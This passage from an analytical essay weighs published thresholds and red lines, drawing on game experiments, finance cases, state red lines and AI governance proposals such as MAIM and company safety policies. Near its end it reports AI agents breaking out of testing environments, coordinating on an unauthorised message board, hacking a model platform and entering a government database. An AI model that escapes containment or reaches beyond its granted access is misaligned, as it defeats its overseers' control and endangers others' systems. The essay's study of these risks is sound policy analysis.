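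An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip raises the chance of avoiding the disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so a selfish player won't buy it. The chip's value equals its cost when the range is 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips wide. The model predicts that groups can cooperate when the range is narrower than this and will fail when it is wider.

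| Threshold | Groups sure to avoid the disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the 140–160 game, no group had any chance, although the range was only ten chips wider.

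The right-hand column is the best laboratory evidence on whether commitments hold. Players made the same kind of non-binding pledge in every game, but they mostly kept it only when they knew fairly precisely how much the group needed. A player who broke her pledge risked causing the disaster herself if the threshold was known, but her contribution hardly changed the odds if the threshold could fall anywhere in a wide range. As the range widened, more players gave either nothing or only their ten cheap chips. A company facing a similarly uncertain threshold might publish reports and run inexpensive tests while avoiding measures that would delay a product.

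In real life, people often start out very uncertain about where a threshold lies and learn more as the danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this with 240 people at an Australian university. Players in groups of six started with $40 each and could contribute money over ten rounds. If the group's total contributions fell short of the threshold, the players lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a narrower range halfway through.

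When the threshold was known, 90% of groups reached $120, compared with 30% of groups that stayed uncertain throughout. The share was 40% when a mid-game announcement placed the threshold between $84 and $156, and 70% when it placed the threshold between $108 and $132. Each version had only ten groups, so the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the narrower range increased contributions in the second half of the game. Still, only two of the ten groups given that range contributed the $132 needed to be certain of reaching the threshold.

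A range of 24 around 120 helped cooperation considerably in Australia, while cooperation failed with a range of 20 around 150 in Magdeburg, so the two experiments don't give a single percentage by which uncertainty has to shrink. The players had different amounts to lose, and the Australians could see each other's contributions and adjust their own. Late information can apparently restore cooperation if it is precise enough.

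Hurlstone and colleagues also review related experiments. Groups that face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups that face none. In a game by Milinski and colleagues, adding a target halfway through modestly improved the chance of reaching the final one. This result mildly supports publishing a series of thresholds, with smaller obligations at the earlier ones, rather than only one at the point of catastrophe.

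### From students to AI companies

In the threshold games, missing the target automatically costs everyone money. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". AI thresholds are different because companies and legislatures choose them, and crossing one doesn't in itself cause a disaster. If experts disagree widely about where the danger begins, publishing an exact trigger point doesn't resolve that disagreement, and developers may behave like the groups with the wide range. The experiments are therefore a stronger argument for research that locates the danger more clearly than for publishing a number.

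An exact number could be harmful if people trust it too much. Groups that knew the threshold gave about what was needed and little more, averaging $119 against a $120 target in the Australian game. That is sensible when the threshold is accurate, but if it is only an estimate, developers who all stop just short of it have no margin for error, even if none of them is gaming the threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that governments impose penalties when a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which uses trade restrictions. A trigger point with a serious penalty would be closer to the known threshold in their experiment than a company's voluntary target is.

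The players in these games also bore the whole loss from failure, whereas much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the companies. In the Magdeburg game, halving each player's loss to €7.50 would halve the critical width to 7.9 chips, so even the 145–155 range would be too wide. A developer that ignores much of the harm to others needs a more exact threshold, or a heavier penalty, before restraint is in its own interest.

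Small stakes matter, but two extra sessions of the currency game suggest that they don't explain the effect of public information. In these sessions, which Heinemann reports, a point could be worth one euro. When the safe payment was 20, cut-offs rose to about 47 with public information and 56 with private information. Students took fewer risks when more money was involved, but they were still bolder with public information. This is weak evidence because there was only one session of each kind.

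The small groups used in laboratory experiments make the results more relevant to AI, because six or ten participants is much closer to the number of frontier developers than the infinitely many players in the theory. In older experiments that Heinemann and colleagues cite, pairs reached the best outcome even in unfavourable conditions, whereas groups of 14 to 16 that needed every member to cooperate settled on the safest and least rewarding one. Results from pairs, like those of Szkup and Trevino, probably overstate how well a whole industry would coordinate.

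AI developers are also much less alike than most laboratory players. One experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, created inequality by making three players in each group of six contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three contributed nothing, which left them richer. Once players could choose, the rich ones still gave much less. Letting everyone make non-binding pledges greatly improved the chance of success, because the rich players could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor ones were willing to believe them. For AI, that would mean the best-funded developers publicly promising to do more than an equal share.

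Researchers have recently started running such games with AI agents. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) put seven language models in a game where each decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and found that reasoning models became free-riders. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is closer to the question of publication. In each period, its agents choose whether to attack or do nothing. The study compares games where agents know only their own history with games where they can all read a shared log of messages. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) examines coordination when some of the communication is corrupted, and warns against generalising from its models to human trust. The same caution applies to generalising to company boards, at least while people make the decisions there.

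## Published trigger points in finance

Financial regulators have published exact trigger points for decades, and investors have far more at stake than students in a laboratory. Three cases show what happened when funds, markets and banks approached a published trigger point. The table shows which of the five publishable items were public in each case.

| | US money market funds, 2016–2023 | China's circuit breaker, January 2016 | US bank stress tests before the 2025 proposals |
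|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in words | Too little ready cash | Too sharp a move in share prices | Too little capital for a severe recession |
| Trigger point | 30% of assets | 5% and 7% | Minimum capital ratios |
| Test | Public formula | Public share index | Public scenarios, secret models |
| Distance to threshold | Published every day | Visible live | Published after each test |
| Promised response | Fund may charge for withdrawals or stop them | Trading halts automatically | Bank must hold more capital or pay out less |

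### Money market funds and the 30% line

Money market funds collect spare cash from companies and households and lend it for short periods, while letting investors withdraw on demand. Prime funds lend mostly to banks and businesses, whose debts are hard to sell in a crisis, so these funds can suffer runs as banks do. After a run in 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required them to keep at least 30% of their assets in "weekly liquid assets", which are mainly cash, US Treasury securities and other assets that turn into cash within a week.

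From October 2016, the SEC let a prime fund's board charge investors up to 2% to withdraw, or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, if the fund fell below 30%. The SEC hoped this would calm a panic. Kara Stein, one of its five commissioners, had warned in 2014 that investors would rush to get out before a fund could lock them in, and two of the five voted against the reform.

Some arithmetic shows why she was worried. Suppose a fund has assets of 100, of which 36 are liquid. If investors withdraw 8.6 and the fund pays them from its liquid assets, it has 27.4 in liquid assets out of a total of 91.4, which is 30%. In general, a fund with w% in liquid assets reaches the 30% threshold after withdrawals of (w − 30)/0.7 per cent of its total assets, so a fund at 45% can pay out 21.4%. Investors who see a published figure of 36% know that fairly modest withdrawals by others could trap their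 money, and if they leave first, they push the figure down for everyone else.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, studied what happened when the Covid-19 pandemic frightened investors. Between 9 and 20 March 2020, institutional prime funds, which serve companies and other large investors, lost about 30% of their assets. In the month before, a fund's liquidity had made no difference to its withdrawals. During those two weeks, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were 6.5 percentage points lower lost about an extra 0.9% of its assets a day, roughly a third of the average daily outflow. The estimated effect was about a third stronger for funds with weekly liquid assets below 40% than for those above 50%.

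Investors might have been avoiding illiquid funds regardless of the 30% line. To check, Li and colleagues looked at a second figure that funds published daily, the share of assets that turn into cash within one day. This share had a legal minimum of 10%, but falling below it did not allow a fund to restrict withdrawals. Investors worried only about getting cash quickly should have watched this figure at least as closely, but it had no significant effect on withdrawals, even near the minimum.

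This comparison is the most relevant part of the study for AI. Investors could see the distance to each threshold, and they ran from the one that might stop them from withdrawing their money. Publishing the distance wasn't enough to start a run unless investors also feared the response to crossing the threshold.

The 2008 run is weaker evidence. It was about as large, and withdrawals didn't speed up as funds' liquid assets approached 30%. But investors in 2008 had no weekly liquidity figure to watch, and Li and colleagues had to reconstruct it afterwards. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the restrictions from that of daily publication. Li and colleagues accept that publication may have made the rush worse.

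Withdrawals also reduce liquidity, so low liquidity could have been their result rather than their cause. To account for this, Li and colleagues used the loans in each fund's portfolio that were already due for repayment during the crisis. These repayments raised some funds' liquidity for reasons unrelated to that week's withdrawals, and liquidity still affected how much investors took out.

Another explanation is that large investors needed cash. Avalos and Xia (2021), in *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress*, used each fund's minimum investment as a rough guide to the size of its investors. Funds with large investors lost 1.7% more of their assets per day than funds with small ones, and liquidity made a significant difference only in funds with small investors. The 30% line may therefore explain less of the run than Li and colleagues suggest. But Avalos and Xia ranked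 funds by their average liquidity in January and February, while Li and colleagues used the figure from two days before each withdrawal. A fund that was well above 30% in February but falling towards it in March would still look liquid in Avalos and Xia's ranking.

European law obliges only some kinds of fund to consider restrictions, when weekly liquid assets are below 30% and withdrawals exceed 10% in a day. This allows another comparison. Dunne and Giuliana (2021), in *Do liquidity limits amplify money market fund redemptions during the COVID crisis?*, found that at the peak of the crisis, funds under this rule tended to have larger withdrawals the closer they were to the minimum. They also cite a French study in which withdrawals from exempt funds had no significant connection with liquidity. But the two groups differ in other ways. Funds under the rule generally let investors cash out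 at a fixed price, which is a separate reason to leave early. From April 2020 onwards, exempt funds also showed a weak connection between withdrawals and liquidity, which the rule can't explain.

Being near the line clearly hurt funds, although none of the US funds used the restrictions. The only one that fell below 30% neither charged for withdrawals nor stopped them, but its investors kept leaving, and in July it decided to close.

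The line also changed how managers behaved, by giving them an incentive to sell longer-term holdings and keep the liquid assets that were meant to pay investors in a crisis. Avalos and Xia found that weekly liquid assets at first rose at the funds with the heaviest withdrawals, while the average maturity of their holdings lengthened, which normally indicates lower liquidity. Managers had apparently replaced short-term private debt with longer-term Treasury securities, which count as weekly liquid whatever their maturity. This was only partly gaming, since Treasuries are usually easy to sell, but it improved the published figure while adding to the pressure on private debt markets that had almost frozen.

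The run stopped after 23 March, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opened a lending facility that helped funds turn hard-to-sell assets into cash. Withdrawals then depended much less on a fund's liquidity, and the least liquid funds recovered most strongly.

The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) concluded that the 30% liquidity line had probably encouraged investors to leave, and removed the link between the line and restrictions on withdrawals. The SEC kept the funds' liquidity public, raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets to 50%, and required funds to report sharp falls in liquidity publicly. Some firms had asked it to let boards stop withdrawals at their own discretion, with no published line. The SEC refused because investors would then have to guess when a board might act, and might run at any sign of trouble. This reasoning counts against the simplest defence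 of secret trigger points, which is that nobody can run from a line they can't see, because hiding the line may only make people who fear the response nervous sooner.

The SEC also created a fee for institutional prime funds, which applies when net withdrawals exceed 5% of a fund's assets. This trigger point is public too, but investors can't tell when a fund is close to it, because yesterday's withdrawals don't reliably predict today's. An AI equivalent might be a published trigger point with tests on unannounced dates. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, also plans to remove the link between liquidity levels and restrictions, and almost everyone who responded to its consultation agreed.

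AI developers face only part of the incentive that drove this run. Investors who left a fund lowered its liquidity, but customers can't lower a developer's test score by leaving. Shareholders might even welcome the news that a company is close to automating AI research, since it suggests a valuable product. A business that depends on a model and expects to lose access when the developer reaches a threshold is the closest match to the fund investors. It may switch to a rival early, which gives the developer a reason to keep its distance from the threshold private or its score low. The fund managers' incentive applies more directly, because a developer can also protect a published number at the expense of what it is supposed to measure.

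### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stock market circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, after its CSI 300 share index fell 45% the previous summer. All trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5% at 1:12 pm and 7% at 1:33 pm, less than seven minutes after trading had resumed. It reports that on 7 January the index was down 5% at 9:42 am, twelve minutes after the market opened. DW reported that the further fall to 7% that day took only one minute of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. In four trading days, the market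 had lost more than 10% of its value.

According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump, but said that it had a "magnet effect", leading investors to sell as the index approached the limits. The theory goes back to a 1994 model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. Traders who need to sell would normally spread their sales over time, but if a halt is near, they sell at once for fear of being unable to sell later. Their sales then make the halt more likely.

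Jian and colleagues found this effect in trading of futures on the index, but it took the form of occasional jumps in price rather than a steady decline. As the index got closer to a trigger, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall in price stayed about the same, but sudden jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely. Traders demanded more liquidity near the trigger, while the supply didn't change significantly. In a comparison period without a breaker, which included a move large enough to have triggered a halt, closeness to the would-be trigger had no significant effect on jumps.

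The published evidence is divided. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* also used data from within the trading day and found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% triggers. However, the market spent only a few minutes between those triggers on one day and about one minute on the other, so there is very little data to settle the matter. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the breaker failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which volatility rises drastically as a market nears a halt. Studies of trading limits in other markets, reviewed by Jian and colleagues, have had mixed results.

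In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts and investors said the triggers were too low and too close together. The first halt gave shareholders 15 minutes to consider that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day. US exchanges set their triggers at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The US market reached the first on four days in March 2020 and never reached the second, so reaching one published trigger doesn't always push a market to the next. The laboratory experiments mildly supported using a series of thresholds, and the Chinese case suggests spacing them widely.

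Here, unlike in the case of a money market fund, no single institution was near the trigger point. The people harmed were shareholders, who either sold in a hurry or couldn't sell at all.

AI developers would face a similar incentive if a law froze all new training once any company reached a trigger point, but let everyone keep the models they already had. A developer halfway through a large training run would want to finish before the freeze. If the distance to the trigger point were public, the developer would know how long it had. The rush would be slower than in a stock market because training runs take much longer than trades, but developers could still skip months of safety testing to finish in time. Keeping the distance secret would make it harder for developers to time the rush. Applying the same restrictions to models finished just before the freeze would remove most of the reason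 to rush.

### Bank stress tests

In May 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators published stress test results for the country's 19 largest banking groups. Ten of them needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. The announcement calmed investors, although naming weak banks during a panic could have caused a run. Ben Bernanke, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, later called the tests a critical turning point in the crisis.

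The regulators had published how far each bank was from safety, as the money market funds did in 2020, but the promised response was very different. The US Treasury had committed to supply any capital that the banks couldn't raise from private investors, so a bank that fell short would become stronger, and investors had little to gain from leaving first. We can't tell how much of the calm came from the published figures and how much from the Treasury's promise, but the Federal Reserve's lending to money market funds in March 2020 suggests that the promise mattered a great deal.

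For AI, this is a reason to decide what happens when a developer reaches a threshold before deciding whether to publish how close developers are to it. A developer has a strong reason to hide how close it is if reaching the threshold only means halting while rivals carry on. It has less reason to do so if reaching the threshold brings help with security and evaluation.

Later stress tests provide better evidence of gaming. *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) explains how the tests work in the European Union. The European Banking Authority publishes a baseline scenario and an adverse one. Each bank uses its own models to project its losses over three years, and supervisors check the projections against benchmarks. The scenarios, the general method and the results are public, but the banks control the models that turn the scenarios into projected losses.

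*Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. It separated changes in projected losses into those from the new scenarios, from changes in the riskiness of a bank's loans, and from changes in the bank's models. Model changes reduced losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenarios. The pattern was stronger among banks that relied more on internal risk ratings.

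A bank may have good reasons to improve a model, and this evidence doesn't reveal anyone's intentions. But honest improvements should sometimes raise projected losses, and there is no obvious reason why they should bring the most relief to the banks that needed it most. The 2016 test had no formal pass mark, but supervisors used the results when they set banks' capital needs, which was enough to make a good result valuable. So leaving out a numerical trigger point, as Anthropic does for its biological threshold, doesn't remove the incentive to look safe.

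AI developers resemble these banks but have more freedom, because a developer usually writes its own tests as well as running them, while European banks all start from the same scenarios. Niepmann and Stebunovs's method suggests a remedy, which is for the developer to run last year's test on this year's AI model. Outsiders can then see how much of a change in the result comes from the model and how much from the test. The developer would have to keep its old tests and give any that are too dangerous to publish to an evaluator.

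The United States took the opposite approach to Europe. The Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test scenarios but runs the calculations itself, and for years it kept its models secret. The usual defence of this secrecy, made by Leitner and Williams, is that banks can game formulas they know. A poor result hurts a bank near the line, because the bank must then hold more capital, which limits what it can pay to shareholders.

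In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to give up most of this secrecy. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo, it would publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations. It would also ask for public comment on the yearly scenarios and any material model changes before using them. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that the board voted 6–1 to seek comment on the plan, and that critics feared gamesmanship.

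Large banks had wanted the Federal Reserve to disclose more about its stress tests for years, and they had taken the matter to court. The Fed responded to that pressure; it hadn't found that gaming was harmless. Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, complained that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. She favours disclosure and expects it to make the tests fairer and more effective.

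Secret AI tests could come under the same pressure once they have binding consequences. A company that can't release a model worth billions of dollars will demand to know how the government reached its decision, and a court may agree that it has a right to know. The classified cyber benchmark of June 2026 faces less of this pressure for now because it is part of a voluntary framework. A legislature that wants to keep tests secret would probably need to provide another check, such as an independent reviewer with access to them.

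Hintze (2026) reported in *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'* that the plan to publish the models was still open for comment in early February 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) gives 21 February as the closing date. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, the board voted to keep banks' existing capital requirements through 2027, when it may calculate new ones with models that reflect public comments. Banks therefore have little to gain from tuning their portfolios for the 2026 test, but they have plenty of time to study the formulas before test results affect their capital requirements again.

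## Declared red lines between states

States, unlike banks, have no regulator or other authority above them, so a government that declares a red line has to convince others that it will act. Political scientists disagree about how much making the threat in public helps.

### Why a public threat may bind

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) gave the best-known argument that making a threat publicly makes it more credible. It models an international crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an "audience cost", mainly a loss of support at home, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

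Suppose fighting would leave a leader 3 units worse off than giving way. A private threat to fight is then a bluff, and an opponent who knows this will ignore it. But if backing down from a public threat would lose the leader support worth 4 units, the leader would rather fight, and the opponent has a reason to give way. However, both leaders may commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is. They then go to war, although at the start each would rather have given way than fought.

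Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, looked for this cost in survey experiments. More than 1,100 American adults read about a country that sends its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to push the invaders out and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both, but nearly half the respondents disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with about a third for the one who had said the country would stay out, a gap of about 16 percentage points. The gap grew when the president escalated further before backing down.

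Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare this penalty with the political penalty for going to war. A leader may accept the penalty for backing down if a war would be even less popular.

Accepting a limit on AI also differs from making a threat, because the government promises to refrain from something. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* extends Tomz's experiment to presidents who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. They lost support too, but less than presidents who backed down from a threat. If voters treat AI similarly, a public promise of restraint would bind a government less than a public threat to punish someone else.

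Survey respondents judge an imaginary president from a short description. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined real crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any audience costs. In these crises, no public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat, because voters cared more about the policy than about consistency. Leaders also avoided committing themselves by warning of "grave consequences" without saying what would trigger them or when. Afterwards they had many ways out, such as claiming that the threat did not cover the opponent's action or that a token gesture had already fulfilled it.

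Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear audience costs will avoid bluffing, so historians will rarely find leaders who incurred them. This is a fair point, but it should not reassure campaigners for AI red lines, because governments will try to avoid making exact public commitments if breaking them is politically damaging.

### What an opponent learns from an exact line

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a different reason for declaring clear limits in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such focal points work because everyone expects everyone else to notice them. Schelling thought that limits in war also depend on focal points. Two enemies can settle on "no poison gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas"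 leaves open how much, where and against whom.

An opponent can also use a clear limit as a guide to what is still allowed. In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman argues that states in a crisis often look for gains that their rival has not clearly said it would fight over. In 1948, the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin without attacking the Western troops there. The Western powers then flew supplies in, so the Soviets had to either accept the flights or fire first. Altman finds that red lines are vulnerable when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. Opponents can therefore exploit vague limits as much as precise ones.

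Iran's response to an Israeli red line looks much like gaming a trigger point. At the United Nations in September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line across a cartoon of a bomb to show that Iran must not finish the second stage of enriching uranium. Analysts took this to mean about 240 kg of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20%, roughly enough for one weapon after further enrichment. By November 2013, Iran had made more than 400 kg but held only about 196 kg as gas, having converted much of the rest to other forms. The red line had limited the stockpile, but Iran had also installed thousands more centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to make a bomb. Even this limited success depended on international inspectors, who measured the stockpile and published the figure every few months.

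President Barack Obama's red line on Syria was much vaguer. In August 2012, he said the United States would change its calculus if it saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". By June 2013, the White House had concluded that Syria's government had used such weapons several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people, and promised military support to the rebels. That August, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American estimate.

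Obama prepared to strike, but then asked Congress for approval, which it looked unlikely to give. More Americans opposed strikes than supported them. As Snyder and Borghard's account would suggest, voters did not insist on a war for the sake of consistency. Obama also tried to distance himself from the threat, as leaders often do, telling reporters, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line." Russia then brokered a deal under which Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical weapons.

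The Syrian case supports both sides of the argument. The threat of strikes probably helped to remove most of a large arsenal, which is more than silence would have achieved. But the line depended on the meaning of "a whole bunch", and the small attacks had tested it. The deal also let Syria keep chlorine, which has many ordinary uses, and international investigators later found that Syrian forces had dropped it on towns.

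Taiwan is the standard example of deliberate ambiguity. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has traditionally declined to say whether it would fight for the island. An unconditional promise to do so might encourage Taiwan to declare independence and so provoke a war. If the United States instead listed the acts that would bring in its forces, China could infer which acts would not, such as seizing a small outlying island. Critics, including Richard Haass and David Sacks in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, reply that as China's forces grow stronger, doubt about the American response makes an attack more likely.

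Most of this ambiguity is about the promised response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on deterrence by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the start of a large-scale attack on Taiwan as the implicit red line, and everyone would notice an invasion. The Taiwan case therefore only weakly supports keeping an AI threshold vague, because people might not agree that a vague threshold had been crossed.

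### Three proposals for AI red lines

Scientists from China and the West met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Signatories of the IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The statement covers five dangers: self-replication or self-improvement without human approval, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of developers or regulators. The *Global Call*, launched 18 months later, is broader and less specific.

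The third proposal relies on threats. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names fully automated AI research as a red line, because a state that achieved it might quickly get far ahead of all others.

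| | Beijing statement | Global Call | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red line** | Five prohibitions | Examples only; governments would choose | Fully automated AI research |
| **Exactness** | Words such as "unduly" and "serious"; no trigger points | Asks for "clear and verifiable" lines | A named activity; no trigger point |
| **Who detects a crossing** | Developers must show that they will not cross | A proposed independent body | Rival states, first by spying and later by inspection |
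| **Response** | Left to governments | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", not specified | Sabotage, rising if necessary to open attack |

None of the three includes a number that a developer could stay just below, but a developer can still dispute the wording or satisfy it with little effort. For example, an AI system that designs its own successor does not cross the self-improvement line if a person approves and assists, and the Beijing signatories do not say how much assistance is enough. An executive who wants to continue could claim that the action is not of the type covered, an excuse that Snyder and Borghard found among statesmen.

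The Beijing statement rules out AI systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Whether these agents crossed the statement's red line depends on what counts as serious, and no institution is responsible for deciding that.

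Schelling's reasoning helps explain why a red line on automated research is hard to place. The natural focal points are no automation and full automation. Developers already use AI in their research, so the first is no longer available, and the second comes very late. MIRI argues that waiting for full automation leaves almost no margin for error, because some researchers expect progress from there to be too fast for a rival to respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, and that greater transparency would let states agree on earlier lines.

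Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid, although nobody knows exactly where that line is. This is weak evidence at best, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague, and want governments to clarify their lines through continuing talks.

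Detection is a harder problem for MAIM than wording. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists limited visibility and difficult attribution among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. MAIM would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a red line if it needs the inspections to detect the crossing. Espionage could solve this if it works well enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it would, because security at most AI companies is lax and large data centres are hard to hide. But spies are more likely to find a data centre than to learn how much of the research inside it is automated.

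The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. Researchers at the think tank RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses much the same thing by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to everyone else.

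MAIM could not work in secret, even though its supporters see value in ambiguity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the regime can slow development without escalation only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. In the terms of global games, the existence of the threat has to be common knowledge, even if the exact trigger is not. A government that had never heard of the red line could mistake sabotage for the start of a war.

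MIRI would set the red line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. States could monitor these much more easily, but this line would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The clearest red line that the two leading AI powers have declared together covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 should stay under human control. This is a good focal point in Schelling's sense because it needs no numerical threshold and leaves little to interpret. But neither country can inspect the other's command systems, so each has to take the other's word. A group of American and Chinese security experts has since proposed going further by putting nuclear systems off-limits to AI interference and requiring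 human control over major cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

The experts' third request, a hotline, made more progress. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported their warning that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. The channel could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack,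 but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

A wider agreement looks distant. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The UN human rights chief called that month for red lines, independent verification and common safety limits, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported.

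The *Global Call*'s deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not reached the agreement it sought. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). He also asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)), which governments would need before they could enforce an exact red line.

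## Whether AI companies have kept their published thresholds

Governments have hardly begun to agree on red lines for AI, but companies have published their own thresholds since 2023, and some of their models have now come close to those thresholds. Anthropic has left the fullest record because it keeps old versions of its policy online, with marked-up copies showing what changed. It has kept promises that were less demanding, but it withdrew the most demanding one before having to fulfill it.

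### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. If its models advanced before the next set of safeguards was ready, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the commitment covered both development and deployment. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, so the commitment was vaguest at the levels where it would be hardest to keep.

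The first real test came in May 2025 and mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold or only come close, and that it applied the safeguards anyway when this happened. That month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters to block dangerous questions and answers. It found that it could do this alone at reasonable cost.

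Anthropic was also rewriting the rules during this period. The table sorts the main changes that Anthropic lists in its policy's changelog.

| Version | Stricter | Looser | Clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|
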